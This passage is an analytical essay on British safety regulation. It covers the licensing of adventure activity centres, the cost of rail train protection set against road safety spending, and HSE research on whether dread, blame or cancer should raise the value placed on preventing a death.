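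The age of the victims is a less straightforward reason. Jamieson limited the Bill to under-18s because children are least able to assess danger, and schools made about three-quarters of the bookings, so many children had little say in which centre they went to. But adult beginners can't judge an instructor's competence much better. In 2021 four adults died on a paddleboarding tour in Pembrokeshire, and its organiser later went to prison for gross negligence manslaughter (CPS, *Woman jailed for gross negligence manslaughter after UK's worst paddleboarding tragedy*). The licensing scheme does not cover adults, and its age limit probably owes as much to how people feel about the death of a child as to any difference in what children and adults can judge for themselves.

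HSE's own explanation is about trust. HSE suggests that society expects "a very high standard of care" from organisations that develop young people by helping them overcome challenges. I think we can reasonably read this expectation as a moral claim rather than a fear.

Parents had left their children with people who were paid to look after them, so they could fairly demand more protection against those people's failures than against bad luck or the weather. That does not determine how much anyone should spend on providing it.

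### Lord Young's proposal to abolish the licence

In 2010 Lord Young reviewed health and safety law for the government, when hostility to safety rules was growing, a trend Almond and Esbester (2016) trace in *Il/legitimate risks?*. His report, *Common Sense, Common Safety*, recommended abolishing the licensing authority and replacing licences with a code of practice. He argued that licensing burdened business, added little to safety, deterred small firms from entering the market and did not cover most of the activities then on offer. The government accepted the recommendation that October.

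HSE's *Proposed replacement for the licensing regime for adventure activities* (2011) set out how the replacement would work in England and gave figures for the existing scheme across Great Britain.

| Feature of the scheme | Figure |
|---|---|
| Licence holders | 916 in 2000; 1,240 in 2011 |
| Fee | £715 for up to three years, or about £390 a year on average |
| Yearly cost to providers, including time spent on inspections | £540,000 |
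| Yearly cost to HSE | £560,000 |
| Deaths during licensable activities | One, in 2005 |
| Prosecutions under the regulations | None |

The number of licence holders had grown by 35 per cent in 11 years, so the fee is unlikely to have deterred many firms. The argument that licensing cost too much was stronger. The scheme cost about £1.1 million a year in total. At the 2001 framework's value of about £1 million per death prevented, it would have to prevent roughly one death a year to cover its cost, which is about as many as Steen's list shows before licensing began. Updating the 2001 value for inflation and counting injuries would lower that number somewhat, but the scheme would still have had to prevent most of the deaths that used to occur.

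HSE estimated that a code of practice would bring a net benefit of £5.2 million over ten years. It assumed that safety would stay the same, because it had no evidence either way and the general duties would still apply. Ten years earlier, HSE had presented the scheme as a case where societal concern outweighed cost-benefit calculations. In the new estimate, HSE included the public's view only as a possible "loss of consumer confidence", a cost to which it gave no monetary value. HSE did not assess the option of keeping licences in England because the government had already made its decision.

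But the scheme was never abolished. HSE had aimed to abolish it by April 2013, but was still issuing updates on its future in May 2014 (Polack, 2014, *Update on the future of Adventure Activities Licensing in GB*). The Scottish and Welsh governments chose to keep a statutory scheme (CPA, *Review adventure activities licensing authority UK*). HSE reviewed licensing again in 2018. The British Mountaineering Council publicised the case for a voluntary, industry-run scheme in *HSE reviews climbing, hill walking and mountaineering provision*, and HSE received hundreds of detailed comments. HSE had already decided against extending licences to voluntary organisations, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

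By 2024 HSE was consulting only on how long licences should last and how to assess applications. In *Adventure activities licensing proposed changes* (2024), it promised to maintain the assurance the scheme provides. In May 2026 HSE was still the licensing authority and could refuse or revoke a licence on safety grounds, according to its *Inspection of adventure activity providers*.

### Whether licensing made children safer

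MPs disagreed in 1995 about whether a licence would have prevented the Lyme Bay deaths. Steen said that St Albans had two highly qualified canoeing instructors on its staff and might well have passed an inspection, although neither of them led the trip. Andrew Miller, a Labour MP and experienced sea canoeist, replied that the Bill would require suitably qualified people to lead. Steen had a point, because an inspector who visits for a few hours can't check who takes each group out afterwards. The two instructors who resigned had written to the managing director. Jamieson's better argument was that, under the Bill, they could have complained to an authority with the power to close the centre.

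The record since then looks good but is weak evidence that licensing reduced deaths. HSE does not make clear whether its count of one death starts with the 1996 regulations or with the 2004 version that replaced them. The nine deaths Steen cites came from three incidents in about ten years. At that rate, one would expect two fatal incidents between 2004 and 2011, or four or five between 1996 and 2011. If the count starts in 2004, having one incident instead of two could easily be chance. A count starting in 1996 would be more encouraging, but some of the earlier deaths may have happened on trips that the scheme would not have covered.

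A teacher told her MP that standards had already improved in the two years after Lyme Bay, before anyone needed a licence. HSE warned in its 1995 survey that vigilance could fade as memories of the disaster did. Regular inspections may have helped to prevent that, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of better training or more careful schools.

In 2011 HSE cited the single death and the lack of prosecutions as grounds for calling adventure activities low risk and ending routine inspections. But centres had achieved that record under inspection, so HSE could not infer from it what would happen once the visits stopped. Injuries would have been a better guide than deaths because there are more of them, but HSE could not identify all the injuries in licensed activities.

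## Train protection and the gap between rail and road spending

Equipping Britain's railways to stop trains at red signals cost more than £500 million, hundreds of times the yearly cost of licensing adventure centres. The same money spent on road safety could probably have prevented several times as many deaths. Two crashes on the main line into London Paddington kept up the pressure to spend it on the railways. In each, a driver passed a red signal, which the industry calls a signal passed at danger (SPAD).

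### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

Seven people died in a train crash at Southall, in west London, in 1997. According to Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, the high-speed train was running with its automatic warning system switched off because of a known fault that nobody had corrected. That system sounds a warning as a train nears a red signal and brakes if the driver does not respond, though a driver can cancel the warning and continue. The train also carried automatic train protection (ATP), a more powerful system then on trial on the line, which would have prevented the crash but was not in use.

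On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed signal SN109 at Ladbroke Grove and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. The crash killed both drivers and 29 passengers and left some survivors with severe burns. Railway Gazette reported criticism of the Thames driver's training. The crash was also the ninth time in just over five years that a train had passed SN109 at red, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*. The Independent reported that Lord Cullen's public inquiry found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack, which was responsible for the track and signals, to respond to earlier incidents.

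After these crashes many people asked why the railway did not already have ATP. An inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash had recommended it, although ATP would not have prevented that crash. In 1995 the government decided against fitting it across the network. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told the Commons that the accidents ATP could prevent caused about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard). The Health and Safety Commission advised him that other safety measures would save more lives for the money. British Rail had estimated the net cost at about £759 million over 20 years, according to a later answer in Hansard. Lord Cullen did not condemn this reasoning, and he found that Thames Trains had acted reasonably in 1998 when it chose not to fit ATP to its trains.

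Ministers had already signed regulations making a cheaper system compulsory in the summer of 1999, before the second crash, at Ladbroke Grove. The crash led Railtrack to promise to finish the work a year early and revived the demand for full ATP.

### How the two systems stop a train

Automatic Train Protection (ATP) supervises a train's speed throughout the journey. Equipment beside the track sends an on-board computer information about how far the train may go and how fast. The computer uses this information, along with the train's weight, length and braking power, to calculate when the train must slow down. It applies the brakes if the driver does not brake in time.

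The cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), acts only at chosen places. It uses two pairs of radio loops on the track. The first pair, some way before the signal, checks the train's speed when the signal is red. One loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the other loop before the time is up. The second pair, at the signal itself, brakes any train that passes the signal at red, whatever its speed.

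The train must then stop within the overlap, the stretch of track between the signal and the point where it could hit something, which is 200 yards as standard. TPWS can stop a train with good brakes at 74 mph within that distance, because the speed trap starts the braking before the signal. But about a third of the network's mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph, and many trains had weaker brakes than the design assumed. TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall. TPWS can also fail without the driver knowing.

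In 1999 Railtrack estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65 per cent of SPAD accidents for about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004, *Evaluating train protection systems*). The cost of TPWS then grew to about £585 million, according to Jonathan Wolff, a philosopher who had advised the rail industry on the ethics of safety (Wolff, 2006, *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*). Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than three-quarters of what British Rail had expected ATP to cost, although the cost of ATP might well have grown too.

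### What the Uff-Cullen inquiry recommended

Professor John Uff, who had investigated Southall, and Lord Cullen held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. They had considerable reservations about TPWS but recommended finishing it as a stopgap. They advised against significantly extending British Rail's ATP, which was old technology. Instead, they wanted regulations to bring in a modern version, the European Train Control System (ETCS), on all trains running at over 100 mph by 2010.

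Uff and Cullen accepted that any future automatic train protection (ATP) system would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support. They held that such analysis should not be the only criterion and noted a general consensus in favour of ATP. An inquiry into rail crashes was likely to find that consensus, since people who might die on the roads because the money went to rail had little reason to attend. Uff and Cullen left the choice between rail and road spending to the government.

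They favoured regulation partly because Railtrack could impose only reasonably practicable new safety requirements on train companies, so a measure that failed that test needed a specific law. The 2001 framework likewise leaves ministers and regulators, not companies, to decide what societal concern requires.

The railway completed TPWS but did not keep to the ETCS timetable. In 2002 the industry argued that rushing ETCS would reduce the number of trains, push passengers onto the roads and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Riddington and colleagues report that the government accepted this. Some passenger groups had warned the inquiry that, once companies had paid for TPWS, they would put off anything better, perhaps for 30 years. They were largely right, since TPWS was meant to be used only until 2009 at the latest, as the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates rail safety,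 says in *Signalling system evolution and historical context*. In 2026 ORR still called it a key safety control on the main line.

In its response to a report by Pam Warren, a survivor of Ladbroke Grove, ORR (2021) said that TPWS had cut the risk from SPADs so far that installing ETCS purely for safety was not reasonably practicable. The economist Andrew Evans, writing in RAIL magazine, put the remaining risk at 0.55 deaths a year and noted that no fatal SPAD accident had happened since TPWS was introduced in 2003. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without TPWS. In *The economics of railway safety* (2013), Evans estimates that fatal train collisions and derailments per train-kilometre in Great Britain fell by about 5.5 per cent a year between 1967 and 2003.

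### The same money on the roads

Estimates of each system's cost per death prevented vary widely, but all are well above the official values of the time. The three official values in the table come from a July 2002 ministerial answer in Hansard. The figure for British Rail's ATP comes from StrategicRISK, the one for accelerated ETCS from Riddington and colleagues, and the other two from Wolff.

| Official value or safety measure | Cost per death prevented |
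|---|---|
| Value used for roads (2000 prices) | £1.14 million |
| Value HSE used to assess TPWS (1997–98 prices) | £2.65 million |
| Value the rail industry used for accidents with many deaths (2002–03 prices) | £3.46 million |
| TPWS | £5 million to £20 million |
| British Rail's ATP, rejected in 1995 | About £11 million |
| ETCS on the accelerated timetable | £75 million |
| Full ATP, as discussed in the mid-2000s | Close to £100 million |

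At the most favourable estimate, the cost of TPWS per death prevented was less than twice the value HSE used to assess the scheme. This was arguably not grossly disproportionate, so TPWS could be justified without appealing to public concern. That argument does not hold at £20 million per death, or for the later schemes. In 2003 the government estimated that ETCS would cost £3.7 billion over 40 years (Hansard) and prevent the equivalent of 56 deaths by reducing SPADs (Hansard). That is about £66 million per death if safety has to justify the whole cost. But safety made up less than 5 per cent of the expected benefits, so ETCS is better seen as a way to run more trains.

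If the government had spent the £585 million for TPWS on road safety schemes that prevented one death per £1.14 million, it would have prevented about 513 deaths. TPWS, at £5 million to £20 million per death prevented, would prevent between 29 and 117. Road spending would therefore have saved between 4 and 18 times as many lives, a range that includes Wolff's rough estimate of ten times.

This calculation assumes that enough road schemes were available at £1.14 million per death prevented. That figure is the value the government placed on preventing a death, and real schemes might have cost less or more. The cheapest would go first, and later ones would save fewer lives for the money. Still, even on the most favourable estimate for TPWS, road schemes would have had to cost an average of more than £5 million per death prevented before TPWS saved more lives for the same money. The calculation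 also assumes that someone could have moved the money from rail to roads. A rail company could not have, but ministers might have, since the public paid for much of the work through subsidies.

The official value for roads is open to question. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, report that the transport department set it at £500,000 in 1988, although the median answers in its own survey pointed to a figure closer to £1 million. The department's adviser had recommended the lower figure partly because a higher one would have upset the balance between safety and faster journeys in road planning. Doubling the value would make TPWS look better, but TPWS would still cost at least twice as much per death prevented as the road benchmark. Doubling the value also would not change how many road deaths the same money could have prevented.

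Riddington and colleagues think that the standard calculation undervalued ATP. British Rail had left out the possibility of a catastrophe much worse than the Paisley crash of 1979, which killed seven people, because it had found no agreed way to allow for one. Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of accidents on the line between Paddington and Didcot 1,000 times, giving each accident a small chance of killing a great many people. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the runs. This supports fitting ATP on some busy lines, a possibility the government had already accepted in 1995, but not everywhere, because the study used a line where two disasters had just happened and argued for valuing a rail passenger's life well above the road figure.

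Caution on the railway can also lead to deaths. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in 2000, killing four people, speed restrictions across the network caused so much disruption that many passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an estimate that the switch to driving may have led to five extra road deaths in the first month.

### Wolff on fear, blame and shame

Wolff calls the case for moving money from rail to road the "irrationality argument". He accepts much of the arithmetic but disputes the conclusion. Standard risk assessment multiplies the harm from a hazard by its probability, so it can show that the Train Protection and Warning System was an expensive way to prevent deaths. That makes the spending irrational only if preventing deaths is the sole aim of safety policy. If policy has other aims, the calculation needs to include them.

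One possible aim is to reduce fear. Most people who run a small risk are never harmed by it, but worrying about it can spoil their lives every day. Wolff argues that campaigns to tell people the facts are expensive and rarely change minds, especially when people distrust the source. He reluctantly concedes that the cheapest way to calm the public could be to spend huge sums on safety devices that are almost useless.

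Blame depends on how a hazard came about. A rat gnawing through a cable, a careless electrician or an arsonist could each cause the same fatal house fire, but many people would put a higher priority on stopping the arsonist. Wolff thinks this is partly moral outrage and partly a reaction to uncertainty, since nobody can predict what an arsonist will do next. He also distinguishes recklessness, negligence and incompetence as grounds for blame, but discusses only malice in detail.

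People feel shame about failures by organisations they belong to or identify with. Managers may spend heavily to avoid an accident "on my watch", and a regulator may do the same for the industry it oversees. Wolff thinks ordinary citizens can also feel ashamed of living in a rich country where a driver's lapse can still cause a train crash.

Wolff proposes treating the cause of a hazard as a basic variable in risk assessment, alongside its severity and probability, and recording how fear, blame and shame respond to all three. He compares two derailments, one caused by bad track maintenance and the other by a car that bursts a tyre and skids onto the line. They could be equally likely and equally deadly, yet the public would blame the railway far more for the first. Multiplying the value of a death by some factor for "societal concern" would miss this difference. Wolff considers the term too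 vague for analysis because it covers so many different reactions. His 2002 report for the rail industry had contrasted people's interests as consumers with their views as citizens, but by 2006 he thought this contrast was also too crude, because it didn't separate a citizen's outrage at a wrong from shame at a national failure.

Wolff wants to keep quantified assessment, because safety always means giving something up. A speed limit of 10 mph would prevent nearly all road deaths, but nobody seriously proposes one. He also thinks refusing to put a value on life could leave workers with dangerous machinery, because employers would have no figure for how much they ought to spend on making it safe. Where nobody feels fear, blame or shame, he sees no need to consider the cause, and thinks the ordinary calculation is mostly adequate. His model describes what influences people and leaves open whether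 those influences should count. He accepts that society, having seen them laid out, might decide to ignore them all and save as many lives as it can.

### Do the three reactions justify train protection?

Public fear does little to justify TPWS. Cartledge's *Railway Safety* (2006), a talk by the safety adviser to the official passenger body, reports no hard evidence that major crashes deterred people from travelling by train. Passengers are also unlikely to be reassured by radio loops they have never heard of. Wolff's own examples of comforting but nearly useless devices, such as the whistle on an aircraft life jacket, are visible to passengers. In 2003, the safety consultant Tony Taig found that passengers would not feel fully safe until rail bosses showed they were competent (Harrabin, 2003, *Rail Safety*). This suggests that improving management would have reassured more people than installing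 TPWS.

Blame applies much better to the two crashes, but it justifies cheaper remedies than TPWS. At Southall the railway already had equipment that would have prevented the deaths and was not using it. At Ladbroke Grove, Railtrack had not dealt with a signal that trains kept passing at red. The proper response to such failures is to repair the equipment, move or change the signal, train drivers and prosecute companies that do none of this. TPWS mainly guards against a driver's momentary mistake, which was the least blameworthy failure in either crash.

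Drunk and speeding drivers are also to blame for killing innocent people, so blame can justify favouring rail only if a company's failures count for more than a driver's. Wolff suggests that they might, since people put more blame on those with a special responsibility for others' safety. HSE's point about trust gives this some support, because passengers pay the railway to take care of something they cannot check themselves. This is a reason to hold rail companies to a higher standard than drivers, but hardly a reason to accept several additional road deaths for each death prevented on a train.

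Shame probably does more to explain why ministers and managers acted than to show whether they were right. About 3,500 people were dying on British roads each year when Wolff was writing, and a country could reasonably be ashamed of that too.

### One value for road and rail

By 2002 David Jamieson, who had brought the Lyme Bay Bill to Parliament, was a transport minister. In the answer that gave the official values, he said that HSE no longer encouraged the rail industry to value a prevented death more highly than the Department for Transport did for roads. HSE had changed its position after expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry and research into what people would pay for safety. Cartledge reports that the Treasury had also discouraged the industry from giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths, because there was no evidence that rail users wanted this. According to Jack's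 *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, the Department for Transport later endorsed a rail value of about £1.6 million.

Under the single value, four deaths in one train crash count the same as four deaths in separate accidents. This change would have made TPWS harder to defend, because at £5 million per death prevented it cost less than twice the old rail value but more than four times the road value. Ministers who want such a measure now have to say openly that public concern justifies the extra cost, which is better than hiding that judgement in an inflated value for a death. They may still want such measures. Evans observed in 2013 that institutional, legal and political pressure often favoured rail safety measures whose benefits fell well short of their costs.

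The rail industry meanwhile tried to find out what lay behind public concern. Cartledge lists six influences that research for its safety and standards board had identified by 2006:

- dread of particular ways of dying, such as burning in a train fire
- a belief that the accident is likely
- unfairness, as when very young people die
- helplessness, because passengers cannot take avoiding action
- culpability, when someone could have foreseen the accident
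- mistrust of the industry's leaders, though not of its train drivers

Dread, unfairness and mistrust also appear in HSE's framework, and culpability is close to Wolff's idea of blame. Cartledge thought that none of the six was easy to quantify but that the industry could not ignore them. He also noted that in the industry's risk model, 55 of the 71 accidental deaths expected each year were among people who were neither passengers nor staff, mostly trespassers. Hardly anyone worried about them, or about drunk passengers who fell from platforms, so spending money only where the public was concerned would have neglected most of the people who died. Cartledge asked whether the public's lack of concern entitled the railway to be indifferent too.

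Current guidance gives public concern little formal role in a company's decisions. *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* (Gilmartin, March 2026) introduces Taking Safe Decisions, the framework from the standards board RSSB, by naming two criteria that drive decisions on new measures, cost and safety. Under ORR's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, companies should leave out costs that passengers bear when they have to use other transport. This exclusion may also cover extra road deaths of the kind that followed Hatfield, so a company could follow the guidance and still make travel as a whole more dangerous.

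ORR has shown more interest in public perception of risk than its guidance on calculation might suggest. In 2021 it said it was discussing the subject with academics and passenger groups, and agreed that the industry could do more to understand how passengers see safety.

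## Experiments on whether dread should raise the value of preventing a death

By 2006 the rail industry had identified dread as one of the influences on public concern. HSE had already allowed for dread in one case, by doubling the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for cancer. HSE repeated the doubling in a draft checklist for companies, which the pipeline operators' group UKOPA published as *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). Companies were to value each death prevented at £1.25 million or more, "x2 for cancer".

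The £300,000 ventilation system in the earlier example prevents a tenth of a death on average. At £1.25 million per death, it costs 2.4 times its benefit. If the deaths are from cancer, it costs only 1.2 times its benefit, and a firm would find it much harder to call the cost grossly disproportionate.

The doubling raised the wider question of whether a regulator that values all deaths equally spends too little on preventing the ones people dread most, since people may be willing to pay more to avoid those deaths. HSE commissioned two experiments on this. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports them, along with a review of societal concerns by the economist Michael Spackman.

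In an earlier survey, several of the same researchers had asked people to compare the value of preventing deaths from different causes. They repeated the survey after the Ladbroke Grove crash.

| Cause of death | Value relative to a road death, before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Rail accident | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fire in a public place | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fire at home | 0.93 | 0.89 |

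Before the crash, people valued preventing a rail death 17 per cent less than preventing a road death. In group discussions, many said they also considered how likely each kind of death was. Someone can dread burning in a train and still think it so unlikely that the money should go elsewhere. To measure dread, the researchers had to separate it from the effect of baseline risk, the existing chance of dying from each cause.

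### Choosing which risk to increase

In late 2003 a team from Newcastle University worked with 78 people in small groups in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London. Each group considered six causes of sudden death, and participants judged whether their own risk from each was above or below average.

The team then replaced the names of the causes with letters. Participants saw only two baseline risks, such as 250 in 50 million and 30 in 50 million a year, and chose which should rise by a small amount, usually 10 in 50 million. Next they said how large the increase in their chosen risk would have to be for them to switch to the other. Later they answered the same questions with the causes named. Murder was one of the two causes in every pair, so the other causes could all be compared with it.

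The switching point gives a relative value. Let *V* be the amount of money a person would give up per unit of risk avoided. A small increase in risk, Δ*p*, is then as bad for them as losing *V* × Δ*p*. If they are indifferent between an increase in cause A and an increase in cause B, the two losses must be equal, so:

*V*(A) ÷ *V*(B) = Δ*p*(B) ÷ Δ*p*(A)

Chilton and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures. Each year, cause A kills 400 people in 50 million and cause B kills 10. With the names hidden, a participant would accept an increase of up to 400 in 50 million in the risk from B to avoid an increase of 10 in 50 million in the risk from A. The formula therefore values preventing a death from A 40 times as much as preventing one from B (400 ÷ 10). The participant then learns that B is a kind of death they dread, and will accept an increase of only 200 in 50 million. The ratio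 falls to 20, so dread has doubled the relative weight they give to B. They still value preventing a death from B only a twentieth as much as preventing one from A, because B is so rare.

### Clear dread but no higher price

The table shows the measure of dread that the Newcastle team trusted most, with pedestrian deaths set at 1. Car accidents have two figures because two sets of groups considered them.

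| Cause of death | Yearly deaths per 50 million people | Dread relative to pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Train accident | 40 | 3.54 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 2.79 |
| Accident at a hazardous plant | 250 | 1.56 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.54 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.29 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.58 and 1.06 |
| Accident at home | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 |

On this measure, people dreaded murder most. The team concluded that people clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, public fires and drowning, that pedestrian accidents caused little or no dread, and that the evidence on the other causes was mixed.

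However, the results depended heavily on how the team averaged the answers. Across the methods they tried, the figure for train accidents ranged from about half the pedestrian figure to nearly 19 times it. One method put the dread of dying in a car at 2,036 times that of dying as a pedestrian, but removing a single extreme answer reduced this to 1.03 times. The journal version, *Dread risks* (2006), mainly used a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme answers.

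To explain why dread had not raised the values in the earlier surveys, the team fitted an equation in which the VPF depends on baseline risk and dread. For the period after Ladbroke Grove, the equation values preventing a rail death at £1.41 million, of which 98 per cent comes from dread. In one set of groups, the value for a car death is almost the same, but 56 per cent of it comes from the higher baseline risk. The team concluded that low baseline risk cancels out the effect of dread, and advised HSE to use the roads VPF, £1.38 million in 2004 prices, for all these causes.

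The equation only weakly supports that advice. The team fitted it to only five values, two of which were the same road figure, and took the measure of dread from different people. It also fits badly. For a death in a fire at home, it predicts about £700,000 before the crash, but the survey value was about £1.16 million. Using the average of the five survey values for every cause would have given smaller errors, both before and after the crash.

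The baseline effect may also be partly a mistake. Of the 71 participants whose strategy the team could classify, 53 tried to bring the two risks closer together, which some described in interviews as "evening up" or "levelling out". Only five participants chose to keep the total risk down. In the invented example, someone who tries to even up the risks accepts 400 more of B to avoid 10 more of A, which raises their total chance of death to 810 in 50 million instead of 420.

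The researchers were reassured by 13 follow-up interviews, in which most people understood the questions and explained their answers. They also point out that the rule is less strange if people ignored the 50 million and treated the risks as large. When death is nearly certain anyway, adding to the smaller of two risks makes less difference. But the participants faced tiny risks, so this does more to explain why they followed the rule than to justify it.

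This weakens the case for a single value more than the researchers admit. If "evening up" is a habit with numbers rather than a considered preference, a regulator has no reason to let it cancel out dread. Without evening up, the preferred measure would make a train death count about 2.2 times as much as a car death. I would still not build that figure into policy, because other ways of averaging the same answers make train deaths less dreaded than car deaths. A single value is a sensible default, mainly because, as the researchers also argue, it is simple to apply and treats people in different situations equally.

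A dread premium would also be unstable. The relative value of preventing a rail death rose by a fifth after the Ladbroke Grove crash, which the researchers attribute to press coverage and the political reaction. They suggest that calmer reporting and publicity about safety improvements could reduce dread, and propose testing this by giving negative, neutral or positive information to three separate groups. If they are right, reducing dread may sometimes cost less than the extra safety spending a premium would justify.

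### What people want as citizens

The companion study, by researchers at the University of East Anglia, Durham and Queen Mary, London, asked 313 people what society should do about deaths in general. Participants compared two groups of deaths that could differ in:

- the number of people who died (10, 15, 25 or 50)
- their age
- how long they had been ill or suffering, and how badly
- who was most to blame.

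The researchers had planned to ask which life-saving programme was better. In trials, too many people mistakenly ticked the less unpleasant death instead of the programme that prevented the worse one, so the final version asked which deaths were worse.

When the deaths being compared differed in only one feature, most participants agreed on which were worse. About 85 per cent thought the deaths of people aged 17 to 40 were worse than those of people over 60. About 83 per cent thought it worse to die after three to five years of suffering than within minutes, and 74 per cent thought deaths caused by business or government were worse than deaths people had brought on themselves. One participant wrote that the country "shouldn't spend money on protecting people from their own stupidity".

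The team used the harder choices to estimate a weight for each feature. The death of a person over 60 within minutes, with little suffering and nobody to blame, counts as 1. The death of a rail passenger aged 17 to 40 counts as 1.834, after adding 0.293 for age, 0.196 for worse suffering and 0.345 because business or government is to blame. The death of a driver of the same age who is to blame for the crash counts as 1.062, after adding 0.293 for age and subtracting 0.231 for blame. The rail passenger's death therefore counts 1.73 times as much as the driver's, which would raise the rail VPF from £1.25 million to £2.16 million.

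Most of the difference disappears when the car user is not at fault.

| Who is to blame for the car death | Weight of the car death | Rail death relative to car death |
|---|---|---|
| The driver who died | 1.062 | 1.73 |
| Nobody in particular | 1.293 | 1.42 |
| Other people | 1.588 | 1.16 |

About four-fifths of the remaining gap comes from the questionnaire's assumption that rail passengers suffer more in their last minutes. The rest arises because participants gave slightly more weight to blame on business or government than to blame on other individuals. The direct answers show the same pattern. When the study compared 25 drivers who had caused their own deaths with 10 rail passengers, 73 per cent thought the rail deaths were worse. When it replaced the drivers with car passengers killed by someone else, only 41 per cent did. The apparent dread of trains in this study was mostly a judgement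 about blame.

A serious weakness of the study is that participants hardly responded to the number of deaths. In the team's preferred version of the model, 50 deaths are only about 1.6 times as bad as 10. When the team made them five times as bad, several of the other weights became implausible. A VPF is a value per death, so if people barely notice whether 25 or 50 have died, their answers cannot show how many deaths of one kind are as bad as one death of another kind.

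When the causes were hidden, 48 per cent of participants thought 25 deaths caused by business or government were worse than 50 that people had brought on themselves. This rose to about 75 per cent when participants learned that the 25 deaths were from asbestos and the 50 from smoking. A similar share, 72 per cent, thought 10 asbestos deaths were worse than 15 from smoking. The researchers warn against relying on the exact weights. They are more confident that age, suffering and blame matter, and think the results could become the basis of a "tariff" of values.

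### The user's answer and the citizen's

The two studies asked people to take different roles. The Newcastle participants answered as users of roads, trains and buildings, and had to think only of their own safety. A user has no reason to care about the age of other victims, and may not care much who would be blamed for their own death. Participants in the other study answered as citizens judging how society should treat other people, so fairness and responsibility came up. They also had no reason to think about their own baseline risks, and nobody asked them to pay for anything.

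I think regulators should base the VPF on the user's answer. The main reason for basing the figure on what people would pay for their own safety is to stop officials from spending more or less on someone's protection than that person would choose. A citizen's disapproval of careless drivers doesn't measure what safety is worth to that citizen.

The citizens' weights would also lead to some odd rules. A crash barrier protects the driver who caused the accident, their passenger and the family in the next car, and it is hard to see why the highway authority should value that driver's life at a third less than the others. The weights would also make the death of someone under 17 count about 1.5 times as much as that of someone over 60. Many people would find that reasonable, but ministers should defend the decision in public rather than hide it in a table of costs.

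HSE can still take the citizens' views into account. A strong feeling that employers must not poison their workers is evidence of societal concern, and it can justify tougher inspections or a new regulation. If HSE also raised the VPF because of that feeling, it would count the same objection twice.

Suffering is different because it matters in both roles. Someone thinking only of themselves could well pay more to avoid two years of painful illness followed by death than to avoid a sudden death. Suffering is therefore a better reason for a premium on preventing cancer deaths than dread is for a premium on preventing deaths in train crashes, though it does not show that the cancer premium should be 100 per cent.

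### Is double the right value for cancer?

Neither experiment tested HSE's doubling directly. The Newcastle study left out slow deaths. The citizens' weights suggest a much smaller premium. If the victims are the same age and an employer is to blame, a cancer death after one or two years of serious suffering counts about 4 per cent more than a fatal accident at work in which the victim suffers for weeks. It counts about 23 per cent more than a death within minutes with little suffering.

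Naming cancer seemed to affect people's judgements in a way that the weights don't capture. With the causes hidden, 73 per cent of participants thought 10 deaths from work-related cancer were worse than the deaths of 15 drivers, and this rose to 93 per cent when the causes were named. Naming accidents at work had no significant effect in a similar comparison. Dread of cancer could explain the difference, but the people who changed their minds wrote about long suffering and about workers who had no choice, and none made a specific or emotional comment about cancer itself. They may have imagined years of negligent exposure, which the description without causes didn't mention.

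Delay also reduces the premium. An asbestos cancer may kill someone 30 years after they breathe in the fibres, and HSE discounts future health benefits at an effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now is worth about 64 per cent of preventing one today. Doubling that value makes it only about 1.3 times the value of preventing a fatal accident this year.

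Later research has concentrated on measuring the harm from cancer in other ways. HSE's *Costs to Britain of Work-Related Cancer* was the first to estimate the total cost to society of new work-related cases, using figures for 2010. It included lost quality of life as well as lost output and medical care. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (2020), by Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, considered how to value an additional year of life. Valuing years instead of deaths could weaken the case for a cancer premium, since a cancer that kills at 75 takes fewer years of life than a fatal accident at 30.

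When to spend more than the expected harm would justify remained an unsolved problem. NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), written for HSE, found that the J-value, a rival method of valuing safety, offered no real way to solve it. NERA suggested looking more closely at the public spending and other costs that particular hazards cause, and developing the work on societal concerns.

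### The values in use in 2026

In November 2026 HSE updated its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. HSE lists no higher value for dreaded deaths and no multiplier for cancer. It refers readers to its separate research on the costs of cancer, and tells analysts to consider whether the standard values suit the kind of harm they are assessing. The 2001 framework still includes the doubling for cancer, and HSE has left it unclear whether analysts should apply it.

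The Treasury's guidance also leaves open whether dread should raise the value of preventing a death. An earlier guide, *Managing risks to the public*, called for wider use of evidence-based values and more research on how they should differ between contexts. *The Green Book* (2026), the government's current guide to appraisal, defines social value to include all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. This seems to include fear that spoils people's daily lives. But that is a reason to count the fear itself, which harms many people who will never have the accident, rather than to place a higher value on preventing each death.

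For a company's own decisions, a dread multiplier may matter less than the test of gross disproportion. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors expected companies to take a precaution for workers if it cost up to three times its benefit, and used factors of 2 to 10 for the public, depending on the level of risk. Those margins would cover most of the premiums in either experiment. The value given to preventing a death matters more when HSE assesses a proposed regulation, because it then compares costs and benefits for the whole country.

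## Attempts to score societal concern

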